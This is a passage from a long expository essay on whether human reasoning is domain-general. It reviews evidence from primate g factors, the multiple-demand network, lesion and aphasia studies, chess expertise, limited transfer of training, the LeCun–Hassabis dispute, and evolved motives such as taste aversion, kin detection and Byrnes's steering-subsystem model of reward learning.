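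The usual standard is also low. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers often look for a factor that every task loads on positively and that explains more than 30% of the variation. With only three tasks, the first factor from the most common method always explains at least a third, even if the tasks are unrelated. Requiring all loadings to be positive helps, but small samples can meet that requirement by chance.

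Comparisons between species have produced larger figures. In one analysis, a single factor explained about 85% of the variation among 24 groups of primates. In another, by Reader and colleagues, one factor explained over 65% of the variation among 62 species, a result Egeland cites against massive modularity. But both groups of researchers had to combine results that others had collected by different methods.

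Amici and her colleagues compared individual results from 99 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and macaques, using comparable procedures. The 17 tasks tested whether the animals could hold back an impulse, remember where food was, follow hidden food as cups changed places, and choose the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. Species differences that held across all tasks explained 17% of the variation, and those that depended on the kind of task explained another 17%. Spider monkeys were best with cloths and strings, orangutans were best at restraint, and great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

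The other 66% was unexplained. Much of this was probably luck, because many tasks had only one to three trials. The small number of trials also makes it hard to tell whether some individuals were better than others at everything. Different people had tested different species, but the task-dependent differences remained at 13% when Amici and her colleagues kept only the three monkey species that one person had tested. They concluded that primate minds are at least partly modular. Their results do not rule out a general ability, but even a species that did better at every task might just have better memory, which every task requires.

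*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a comparison in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world and much better on social ones. If humans were just apes with more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. The result fits the idea that humans are especially good at learning from others, but it is weak evidence about adults, because children of that age are far from their adult ability to solve new problems.

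### The multiple-demand network

Even the best explanation of g would not settle whether people have a general reasoning mechanism, so researchers have looked for one in the brain. When neuroscientists scanned mathematicians and programmers, both groups used parts of the *multiple-demand network*, which the neuroscientist John Duncan named for its role in many kinds of difficult task. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists its regions as parts of the outer and upper surfaces of the frontal lobes, the anterior insula (in a fold beneath them) and the intraparietal sulcus. People use these regions to hold information in mind, suppress a habitual response or switch attention.

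In the frontal lobes the network lies right beside language areas, and averaging many brains could blur the two together, so researchers locate it separately in each person. A volunteer in a scanner has to remember four squares in a grid of 12, or eight on harder trials. The areas more active on the harder trials belong to her network. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher compared hard and easy versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations, and found that the harder versions activated much the same areas in individual people, so the overlap between tasks was not an effect of averaging.

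A brain scan cannot distinguish one set of general neurons from several specialized sets mixed together, because each point in the image covers many neurons. Recordings of single neurons in monkeys help distinguish these possibilities. According to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, neurons in the corresponding regions respond to whatever information the animal needs at the current step of a task.

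### Dividing a hard problem into easy ones

Duncan thinks people use the multiple-demand network to divide a complex problem into simple parts and attend to each part separately. For example, a puzzle might have a white square and a black square in its top row, and a white circle and a blank space in its bottom row. Someone who attends only to shape sees that the missing figure is a circle, and then, attending only to colour, sees that it is black. Each step is easy, but when there are three or four features, people who try to take in everything at once lose track.

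In 2017 Duncan and his colleagues tested this with similar puzzles, which were trivial once people divided them into parts. The puzzles made few demands on memory or speed, but people with low *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, still did badly. The same people did far better when the layout separated the parts for them, so they evidently could do each step but had trouble working out what the steps were.

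People also fail to follow rules they understand. *Binet's Error* describes a task in which people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides at a signal. Many people with frontal damage ignore the signal, even though they can repeat the instructions correctly. Extra rules cause a similar problem. *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence* cites an experiment in which people had either two or four rules but used only one at a time. People with lower fluid intelligence did worse with four rules, even though the current step was no harder.

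Duncan's account of a domain-general mechanism is plausible because almost any long task has steps. A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 has to ignore the 3 while she deals with the 5, and the Yanomamö hunters had to seal the burrow's exits before listening for the armadillo. But people have to know something about a problem to divide it usefully. Colour and shape are obvious parts of a puzzle, but it is harder to see how to divide Bombelli's equation. Duncan's account therefore still faces part of Fodor's problem of explaining how people find the facts that matter.

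### Brain damage and fluid intelligence

If people need the multiple-demand network to solve new problems, damaging it should make them worse at it. Doctors had long been puzzled that people with frontal lobe damage often kept a normal IQ. Duncan proposed that this happens because IQ tests also measure learned knowledge, such as vocabulary, which can survive the damage.

Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, studied 80 people with damage to limited parts of the cortex. Damage to the frontal and parietal regions of the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage elsewhere did not. But language areas lie beside those regions, so damage to them could have explained part of the loss.

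In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, returned to the same 80 patients to separate the two effects. Their method had three steps:

1. They mapped the multiple-demand network in 63 healthy people and the language network in 220. The maps gave the proportion of people in whom each point belonged to each network.
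2. They added up every point of each patient's injury, weighted by those proportions. A cubic centimetre where 40% of people had the network counted as 0.4.
3. They estimated how well each patient would have done on two tests of new problems before the injury, from age and the ability to read irregular words, and subtracted this from the patient's actual result.

They also counted how many words beginning with F, A or S each patient could produce in a minute, and adjusted the scores to remove the effect of general ability. The table gives the correlation of each result with the amount of damage. A negative number means patients with more damage tended to do worse.

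| | Damage to multiple-demand network | Damage to language network |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Producing words | 0.17 | −0.28 |

The opposite patterns make it unlikely that large injuries simply impaired everything. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. The two analyses also used the same people, so the second did not independently confirm the first. Woolgar and her colleagues excluded patients with obvious *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage, so their results provide little evidence about severe language loss. They acknowledged that damage to the fibres connecting brain regions might matter too. A separate study of 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), linked low g to damage in frontal cortex, parietal cortex and those fibres.

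A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), reached a different conclusion about the network. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues gave 12 puzzles from Raven's matrices, a standard test, to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes about 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7 and those with right frontal damage 6.5. Only the frontal patients did significantly worse than healthy people. How much of an injury lay in the multiple-demand network did not predict the score. The study also failed to reproduce the earlier result for parietal damage, although it had 20 patients with damage to one parietal lobe and Woolgar's group had only seven.

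But their test of the network was weak. Of the patients with brain scans, 153 had some damage to it and only 23 had none. They also measured the percentage of each injury that fell inside the network, not how much of the network was lost. A 2-cubic-centimetre injury entirely within the network would score 100%, while a 50-cubic-centimetre injury that destroyed 10 cubic centimetres of it would score only 20%, despite destroying five times as much of the network. The studies are strong evidence that people need the frontal lobes to solve new problems, and weaker evidence that they need the whole network.

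In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report that loss of fluid intelligence predicts patients' difficulties on several standard laboratory tasks, but not on a more realistic one. Organizing everyday activities, such as a morning of errands, therefore depends partly on abilities that fluid intelligence tests do not capture.

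### Reasoning after losing language

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that adults need no language for any kind of thought that researchers have tested. The best evidence comes from people with severe aphasia. Varley and colleagues (2005) described three men who could no longer reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve both.

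In 2007 Nicolai Klessinger, Varley and a colleague reported that one of these three men could also still do algebra. He could simplify b − (a − c) + a about as well as a numerical expression of the same form. He had to respect the brackets, which group symbols much as grammar groups words. Fedorenko and her colleagues cite other patients who can plan, reason about causes or work out what someone else believes.

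Brain scans also separate the two abilities. To find someone's language network, researchers compare her brain activity when she reads sentences with her activity when she reads lists of made-up words. The network responds strongly to sentences, whether people read, hear or produce them, but not to arithmetic or logic puzzles. The multiple-demand network shows the opposite pattern. When programmers read code, it also responds more than the language network does.

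Fedorenko and her colleagues call the evidence from patients "unequivocal", though results from groups of patients are more mixed. Cipolotti and her colleagues note that some researchers found that aphasia lowered scores on Raven's matrices and others did not. A large stroke can damage both language areas and the areas near them, so many people with aphasia will also reason badly. But a few who reason well are enough to show that adults can reason without most of their language.

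The linguist Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, objects that Fedorenko and her colleagues never define language, thought or communication, and that the location of brain activity cannot reveal what language is for. He defines language as an abstract system for combining symbols, which people use mainly to create thoughts, and he counts logic as part of it. On that definition, the man who simplified algebraic expressions was still using language, and only a patient who had lost the ability to combine symbols of any kind could refute the claim that thought requires language. But by defining language this way, Watumull gives up the more interesting claim that people need the words and grammar of a natural language such as English to reason.

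Other critics argue that language is widely distributed across the brain, and Fedorenko and colleagues have published a reply. If these critics are right, scans of the language network could miss language processing elsewhere. The critics would still have to explain the evidence from the patients, who had trouble with language itself.

A better objection is that the patients had all learned language before they lost it. The man who could still do algebra, for example, presumably learned it from a teacher who talked to him. Children might need language to build abilities that adults can use without it. Fedorenko and her colleagues accept that the evidence on this is complex and controversial. Their scans and patient studies do not refute Spelke's proposal that language helps children combine ideas, but they count against the stronger view that adults must use sentences to do so.

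### Specialized networks beside a general one

Besides the language network, people have a network for thinking about what others believe and want. It responds little to difficult puzzles, and the multiple-demand network responds little to this social reasoning. So evolutionary psychologists were right that some reasoning depends on specialized parts of the brain. It also makes sense that R.M., the patient who had trouble detecting cheaters, could still reason about precautions.

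Their strongest claim, that the mind has no important domain-general mechanisms, is much less well supported. People use the same regions for arithmetic, code and remembering locations, and none of these is a single problem that our ancestors faced. A defender could call the multiple-demand network a module specialized for organizing the steps of a task, but only in Barrett and Kurzban's broad sense of "module", which leaves room for general mechanisms.

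The evidence fits Fodor's account better, because he separated specialized systems for language and perception from a more general capacity for solving problems. But he doubted that this capacity would have a particular place in the brain, and the multiple-demand network has one. He was also wrong to attribute all reasoning to general systems, because people have a specialized network for understanding other minds.

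All the theories can explain g, so it does not favour domain-general reasoning. Brain scans and patients with frontal damage provide better evidence for it, but they do not show that a general mechanism can do much by itself. Someone who divides a problem into parts still needs to know what to do with each part. This favours something like Samuels's Library Model, in which general mechanisms draw on specialized knowledge, except that some of what they draw on seems to be specialized mechanisms.

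The network also cannot by itself explain why only humans do algebra, since monkeys have corresponding regions. Some researchers have suggested that its expansion gave humans their distinctive abilities. A larger network might let people keep track of more steps, but nobody worked out algebra from scratch in one lifetime, and students still have to practise it.

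## Expert skill and how little of it transfers

For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether practising algebra makes a student better at anything besides algebra. Much of what they know about practice comes from chess, where ratings measure skill precisely and masters seem to have extraordinary memories.

### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but start with better ones. He also found that a master who sees a game in progress for five seconds can set up nearly all the pieces on an empty board. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used positions with 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, calmer positions in which no exchange of pieces was under way, and random arrangements of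 the same pieces.

| | Real positions, pieces correct | Calmer real positions, share correct | Random positions, pieces correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 81% | about 2 |
| Strong amateur | about 8 | 49% | about 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | 33% | about 3 |

The chess master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were in arrangements that made no sense as a game, so his memory was not better in general. He also was not simply remembering famous games, since he did almost as well on the five calmer positions he did not recognize as on the four he did.

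Chase and Simon explained his performance by *chunking*. A chunk is a familiar group of items that a person recognizes as a unit, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. If a master can hold about five chunks in mind and each contains four or five pieces, he can remember more than 20 pieces. Players tended to place a few pieces quickly, then pause for more than two seconds. Pieces placed without a pause between them were more likely to be related than pieces separated by one, for example because one defended the other, which suggests that each burst was a chunk.

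People see different chunks in the same pattern depending on what they are looking for. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes an experiment with go and gomoku, two games with the same board and stones but different aims. People saw one pattern twice, the second time rotated and with the colours swapped so that nobody noticed it was the same. When they thought it came from a game of go, they remembered the stones that mattered in go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku, and the advantage reversed when they thought it came from gomoku.

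Strong chess players remember random positions slightly better than weak players do, although textbooks came to repeat that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that in 12 of 13 experiments the strongest players remembered more of the random positions than the weakest did. If skill made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 0.17%. The advantage was about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five for real positions. Chunking can explain it, because someone who knows enough patterns will occasionally find one by chance in a random position.

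The original study had other weaknesses. It included only one master, who was out of practice, and players may have picked up only as many pieces as they could hold in one hand, which would have made their chunks look small. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) proposed that a master's most familiar chunks grow into *templates*, larger patterns with slots for details that vary from game to game. Masters can fill these slots in seconds, which explains why their recall hardly suffers when they do a distracting task right after seeing the board.

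Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master knows 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, and psychologists often quote 50,000. A critic, Dennis Holding, thought 2,500 might be enough if players could recognize a pattern anywhere on the board. But players remembered positions less well when researchers mirrored the board or shifted the pieces, so a large part of their knowledge is tied to particular squares. At Gobet and Simon's normal learning rate of five to ten seconds per chunk, a player could store 50,000 chunks in 70 to 140 hours. Simon and Chase thought mastery took about 10,000 hours. Players presumably spend the rest of that time encountering the patterns, learning which moves suit them, and relearning what they forget.

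In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and his colleagues combined many studies and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and general mental ability, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in skill. Gobet and Simon's 1996 statement that researchers had found no link now looks too strong. The correlation could arise because people who reason well learn chess faster, even if chess doesn't improve reasoning.

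### Eighty digits and seven letters

Following one person from the start of training avoids that problem. In 1978 William Chase and Anders Ericsson began to train Steve Faloon, a student with an average memory, to repeat random digits read to him at one per second. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that after four sessions Faloon thought he could never get much beyond eight or nine digits.

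In the next session he remembered 11 digits. He was a keen long-distance runner and had begun to turn digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile (Chase and Ericsson, 1980, *Skilled Memory*). No running time has 96 seconds in it, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6. After more than 250 hours of practice over two years, he could repeat about 80 digits, and his best was 82.

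To check that the codes mattered, the researchers gave him sequences that he could not turn into times, and his span fell by about 20%. When every group of digits could be a time, it rose by more than 25%. To keep the groups in order, he arranged them in a hierarchy, with groups of three or four digits inside larger groups, and those inside larger ones still. Another volunteer coded digits as dates, so that 9365342 became 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965. She tried to remember her codes without a hierarchy and got stuck at about 18 digits.

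After two years of practice with digits, Faloon could still repeat only about seven random consonants. The practice had not enlarged his short-term memory. He had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory using what he knew about running, which didn't help with letters. He could teach his method to another runner, who reached 68 digits, more easily than he could extend it to letters. He could perhaps have learned to remember long strings of letters, but he would have needed a new code and many more hours of practice.

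### When people miss a useful analogy

Teachers once defended Latin and geometry by arguing that they trained the mind for everything else. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a simple version of this idea. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they improved, then tested them on larger shapes and different ones. People improved only about a third to a half as much on these, although the task was still to estimate an area. Thorndike concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share the same elements. In 1924 he reported testing more than 8,000 high school students twice, a year apart. The subjects they had studied made very little difference to how much their reasoning improved.

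"Elements" is as hard to define as "domain". Two problems can share a solution and nothing else, and people often fail to notice the shared solution. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Some participants first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once.

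A textbook chapter, *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, reports that 10% of people solved the puzzle without reading the story and 30% solved it after reading the story. When the researchers also suggested using the story, 75–92% succeeded. Since 10% would have succeeded anyway, the story alone helped about two in nine of the others, and the story with a hint helped at least seven in ten.

The hint did not explain how the story applied. Most people could work that out once they had the hint, but they hadn't thought of the story on their own, although they had just read it. Fodor's problem of how people find the facts that matter therefore limits transfer even when someone has the right knowledge. People can get better at noticing when something they know is relevant. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak reported that people who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it without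 a hint, apparently because the comparison drew attention to the principle.

Reading one story is very little training, and the story gives people the solution. In another experiment, which Davies (2003) summarizes, people had to solve the general's problem themselves, and only 49% thought of dividing the army.

### Chess, music and memory training

Schools and companies have offered much longer training in the hope of far transfer, and some early results looked good. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for children. Children who took the lessons scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on school and mental tests, the equivalent of 5 IQ points. But almost none of the studies had an *active control group*, which spends the same time on another engaging activity. Without one, the chess players may do better because of extra attention, excitement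 about something new or the expectation of improving.

Sala and Gobet then ran their own experiment with 233 schoolchildren, some of whom had 25 hours of chess, while others played draughts or had no extra lessons. Afterwards the groups did not differ significantly at mathematical problems. In a much larger trial in England, researchers randomly chose which of about 100 primary schools would get 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, the children who had the lessons were no better at mathematics than those who had not.

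Music shows the same pattern. In 2020 Sala and Gobet analysed 54 studies of almost 7,000 children. Music lessons seemed to raise scores by about 0.2 standard deviations in studies that did not assign children at random and had no active control group, but the effect was close to zero in better-designed studies. Bigand and Tillmann reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that a small benefit remained, so researchers still disagree about whether there is a small effect or none.

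Training working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, seemed more promising because so many tasks depend on it. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues had people practise keeping track of squares and spoken letters for up to 19 days. The trained people improved more on tests of fluid intelligence than untrained people did. In 2013 Thomas Redick and his colleagues gave people 20 sessions of similar training and added an active control group, which practised searching for shapes on a screen. The trained group became much better at the training task but not at the tests of fluid intelligence.

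In 2019 Sala, Gobet and several colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of cognitive-training programmes. Working-memory training made people better at other memory tasks, which is near transfer. Average far transfer, to dissimilar tasks, fell to zero once they corrected for placebo effects and publication bias.

### What a year of school adds

Schooling is the best evidence against the view that training never raises general ability. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people. People who are good at tests tend to stay in school longer, so they used only studies that tried to separate the effect of school from the abilities people started with. There were three kinds, and each gave a different estimate of what a year of school adds:

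- Some compared people who had the same score on an earlier test but went on to have different amounts of schooling. The gain was about 1.2 IQ points a year.
- Some used changes in the law that kept children in school longer. The gain was about 2.1 points.
- Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The gain was about 5.2 points.

The average was about 3.4 points, and some of the benefit seemed to last into old age. The birthday studies tested children who were still at school, so part of their larger gain may fade.

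IQ tests include vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, all of which schools teach, so much of the gain from schooling could be near transfer from many subjects at once. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested this with about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took others at 70. The data best fitted a model in which schooling improved particular skills directly, without raising g.

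Schools also teach children to reason from the information a problem gives them. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there were, some who had never been to school said they couldn't tell because they had never been there. People with a little schooling usually answered. They had probably learned a convention of tests and lessons rather than a new ability to draw inferences, but that convention helps with almost any written problem.

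Learning to read without schooling does not seem to improve reasoning in general. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school and use it mainly to write letters. In 1981 they reported that people who could read only this script did better on tasks that resembled its use, such as giving clear instructions to someone who is not present, but had no general advantage in reasoning.

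The failures of chess and music lessons are consistent with the school results. A school year has about 900 hours of lessons, so if an hour of chess raised IQ as much as an average hour of school, 25 hours would add about 0.1 points, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. The experiments do count against the claim that a few weeks of the right exercise can raise IQ as much as years of school.

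### Learning any subject without transferring much

Humans have learned calculus, law and programming, yet learning one of them helps little with the others. These facts are compatible because participants in transfer experiments can already learn before they practice, and the experiments measure only what the practice adds.

Most of what practice adds is specific to the task practiced. A chess master's patterns don't help with reading a contract, and neither do Faloon's running times. The ability that let Faloon invent his codes would be useful in law school, but he had it before he began practicing. This fits Samuels's Library Model, in which a general mechanism draws on separate bodies of knowledge.

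Some subjects help with many others. Physics students need algebra, and nearly all students need to read. But algebra helps in physics because physicists write their theories as equations, so the student is still doing algebra. Teachers can arrange this kind of transfer by teaching the useful subjects first, as school curricula do.

### The dispute over whether humans are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that human generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

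In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth researcher argue that people adapt superbly to the kinds of task that mattered in evolution but cannot reach a high level at many others. We call Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, good at chess only because other humans are worse, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They think people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

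Carlsen's losses to computers are evidence about the highest level people reach, whereas generality concerns how many different things someone can learn to do reasonably well. A person who learns the rules of chess in an afternoon and plays a sensible game within a month has learned something none of her ancestors needed, even if a phone could easily beat her. LeCun is right that people cannot search millions of positions, but chess masters compensate by learning patterns.

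Goldfeder and colleagues think we should judge intelligence by how fast it acquires new skills, which makes chess an awkward example for them. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero took about nine hours to learn to play better than any human, but it played 44 million games against itself in that time. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. Whether AlphaZero learned faster than a human therefore depends on whether we count hours or games.

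Another of their arguments rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of learning is best for every possible problem. If a hidden rule answers yes or no to each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2^1024 possible rules. A learner who has seen the right answer for 1,023 combinations still has two rules left, one that gives yes for the last case and one that gives no. If every rule is equally likely, she can only guess. This proves that no person, animal or machine can learn everything, but not that people are limited to what foragers needed. Real subjects such as chemistry have regularities that a learner can use.

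Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to the podcast by saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which would do well in every possible environment. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, it could in principle learn anything computable.

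A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time could follow the instructions of any program, but this is a weaker argument for general intelligence than it sounds. A 1980s home computer with unlimited storage could do the same, and nobody calls it intelligent. Following a program is also much easier than discovering one. People are slow at it, too. Someone who carried out one step per second for 16 hours a day would need about 50 years to complete a billion steps, which a laptop can do in a second. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

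Hassabis's better argument was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The 747's engineers relied on accumulated knowledge, but each had to learn subjects that no forager studied. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that engineering is within the range of tasks humans evolved for, since it uses abilities such as spatial reasoning and planning. They would then need a way to tell whether a subject is in that range before anyone tries to learn it.

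One of their own examples, echolocation, shows how hard that is. They say animals can do it and humans cannot do it at a high level. Bats are far better at it than people, but some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2021 Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and their colleagues reported that both blind and sighted volunteers learned to do this in ten weeks, well enough to judge the size of objects and steer through simulated corridors.

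## General reasoning and specific motives

With ten weeks of practice, people can learn to judge an object's size from its echo, but the same amount of practice probably could not teach them to enjoy the smell of rotting meat or to prefer a stranger's children to their own. The contrast suggests that people have broad abilities, and can reason about almost any subject, but inherit motives that concern particular things, such as food, kin, status and disease. Their capabilities and dispositions would then come from different kinds of mechanism, and a new environment could affect one more than the other.

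### Why reasoning needs goals from elsewhere

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1740 that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, turned this into an argument about how minds develop. A learner can observe that a plant makes people sick, but not that sickness is bad. A mother treats a human infant as something to care for, a predator treats it as food, and a louse treats it as a home. These responses differ because the animals' brains differ, so a mind that began with no preferences could never acquire any by observing the world.

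AlphaZero taught itself chess, but its programmers had to specify that a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. If they had swapped the numbers, the same method would have trained it to be good at losing.

The argument would be weak if a single general motive were enough. To show that it is not, Tooby and colleagues imagine a program that chooses foods for their kindness and friends for their flavour. Two areas are separate domains of motive if no single set of standards would lead to good choices in both. Eating and sex therefore need separate motives, whereas walking needs none of its own, because people walk to get other things they want. This test divides the mind into domains more clearly than any found in the dispute over reasoning modules.

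Like Cosmides and Tooby's argument about helping cousins, this argument concerns dispositions and gives little support to massive modularity. It establishes that some motives must be innate, but not how many, and its proponents accept that the real debate is about the number. They also point out that motives require some knowledge, since nobody can fear snakes without being able to recognize one. But they think a crude detector may be enough at first, which leaves most of what people know about snakes to be learned.

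Some people seem to reason normally about right and wrong without the usual motives. In 2010 Maaike Cima and her colleagues reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. The study was small, but its findings fit a common description of psychopaths as people who know the rules but do not care about them.

### Taste, illness and snakes

Evolved motives can also determine what an animal learns. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats water sweetened with a little saccharin, from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. Some of the rats then got an electric shock, and others became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium. After several rounds, the researchers tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but still drank the sweet water.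 The rats that had been ill did the opposite.

Every rat had been exposed to both signals before its punishment, so a learner that connected events that occurred together should have come to avoid both. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers objecting that it had too many treatments and others that it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste and got the same pattern.

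*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later researchers added. For example, a sick rat might avoid any strong taste, and a shocked rat any noise, without having connected two events. Adult rats might also have learned from experience that bad food causes illness. In 1982 Gerald Gemberling and Michael Domjan reported the same selective pattern in one-day-old rats, which had little time to learn this.

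Animals can inherit a similar bias in what they learn from others. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory monkeys videos of another monkey that seemed terrified of a toy snake or of some flowers. The monkeys learned to fear the snake but not the flowers. Tooby and colleagues point out that American children often fear snakes, wild animals and the dark but rarely fear cars, stoves or stairs, which are much more likely to hurt them. Tooby's group thinks an evolved system uses other people's fear to adjust how dangerous snakes seem, but does not do the same for just any object.

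### How people recognize a sibling

People need to recognize their siblings to help them and avoid incest, but they cannot observe genes. In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. Consistent with this, unrelated children who shared a communal nursery on an Israeli kibbutz rarely married one another.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for the cues people use to recognize their siblings. They argued that a child could not learn these cues from experience, because checking whether a cue identifies siblings requires already knowing who they are. They predicted two cues. The first was seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. The second was the number of years spent living together before adulthood, which younger siblings would use because they were not yet born when their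 older siblings were babies.

More than 600 people, most of them young adults, answered questions about their families. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated their disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked how wrong sibling incest was when other people committed it. Younger siblings who had lived longer with an older one were more helpful and reported more disgust. Older siblings mostly responded to the other cue. The table gives correlations with how much older siblings helped a younger one, across 128 pairs.

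| Cue | Correlation with helping | After adjusting for the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling's early care by the same mother | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Years living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Among older siblings who had the stronger cue, years together no longer predicted disgust or moral judgments either. Lieberman and her colleagues infer that people combine the cues into one internal estimate of relatedness, and that a higher estimate raises the motive to help and lowers sexual interest. Judgments of incest tracked the years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex but not with one of the same sex, which counts against the family's general stability as the explanation for the link with years together.

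The evidence is correlational, and Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that people might use another cue that correlates with these two. They also had no record of what participants saw as children. Participants scored on the maternal cue if they had lived with the sibling from birth and were certain they shared a mother, so the score partly measures a belief. Still, years together predicted help and disgust even when participants believed the sibling was a step-sibling or adopted, so what people knew did not replace that cue in those families.

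### An innate system that trains a learning system

These experiments concern motives directed at things our ancestors also encountered. People now want many things that did not exist then, and a theory has to connect these new wants with the old ones. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports that Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, explains this connection by dividing the brain into two interacting systems.

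The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain. Byrnes thinks it begins life without useful knowledge and builds a model of the world by predicting what the senses will report next. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, consists of circuits that genes specify in some detail. Some of these circuits produce behavior on their own, as when a mouse flees from a dark shape expanding overhead. Others send the learning subsystem signals such as *reward*, which strengthen whatever led to them.

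Genes can connect the taste of sugar to a reward because every baby has sugar receptors on its tongue. But each person's cortex has to learn concepts such as debt or a gold medal, and nobody could specify in advance which cells will represent them, so genes cannot connect these concepts to anything. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many learned predictors, each of which predicts a single innate signal, such as sweetness, salivation or fright, from whatever the person is seeing or thinking. The thought of eating a cake might then produce predictions of a sweet taste soon and no pain, to which the innate circuits can respond. If they respond well, the thought persists, and if they respond badly, another replaces it.

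Byrnes presents this as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists. His claim that the cortex starts without knowledge fits the finding that monkeys who never saw a face developed no brain region for faces. It fits Spelke's account of core knowledge less well, unless circuits outside the cortex supply newborns' expectations. The rest of his model would hold even if the cortex had some inherited knowledge, since people would still have to learn what a medal is.

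### How a reward comes to attach to money

A four-year-old who likes sugar and has no interest in coins gets one from her grandmother and buys a sweet with it. Byrnes draws on a standard theory of how her liking spreads, *temporal-difference learning*, in which a learner adjusts its estimate of how good each moment is in the light of what comes next:

V(now) ← V(now) + α[r + V(next) − V(now)]

where

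- V is the estimated value of a moment, which starts at 0.
- r is the innate reward that arrives on the way to the next moment.
- α is how fast the learner changes its estimates.

The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the learner expected and what it got. Suppose the taste of sugar is worth 10 and α is 0.5. Each time the girl buys a sweet, she holds the coin, then holds the sweet, then tastes it.

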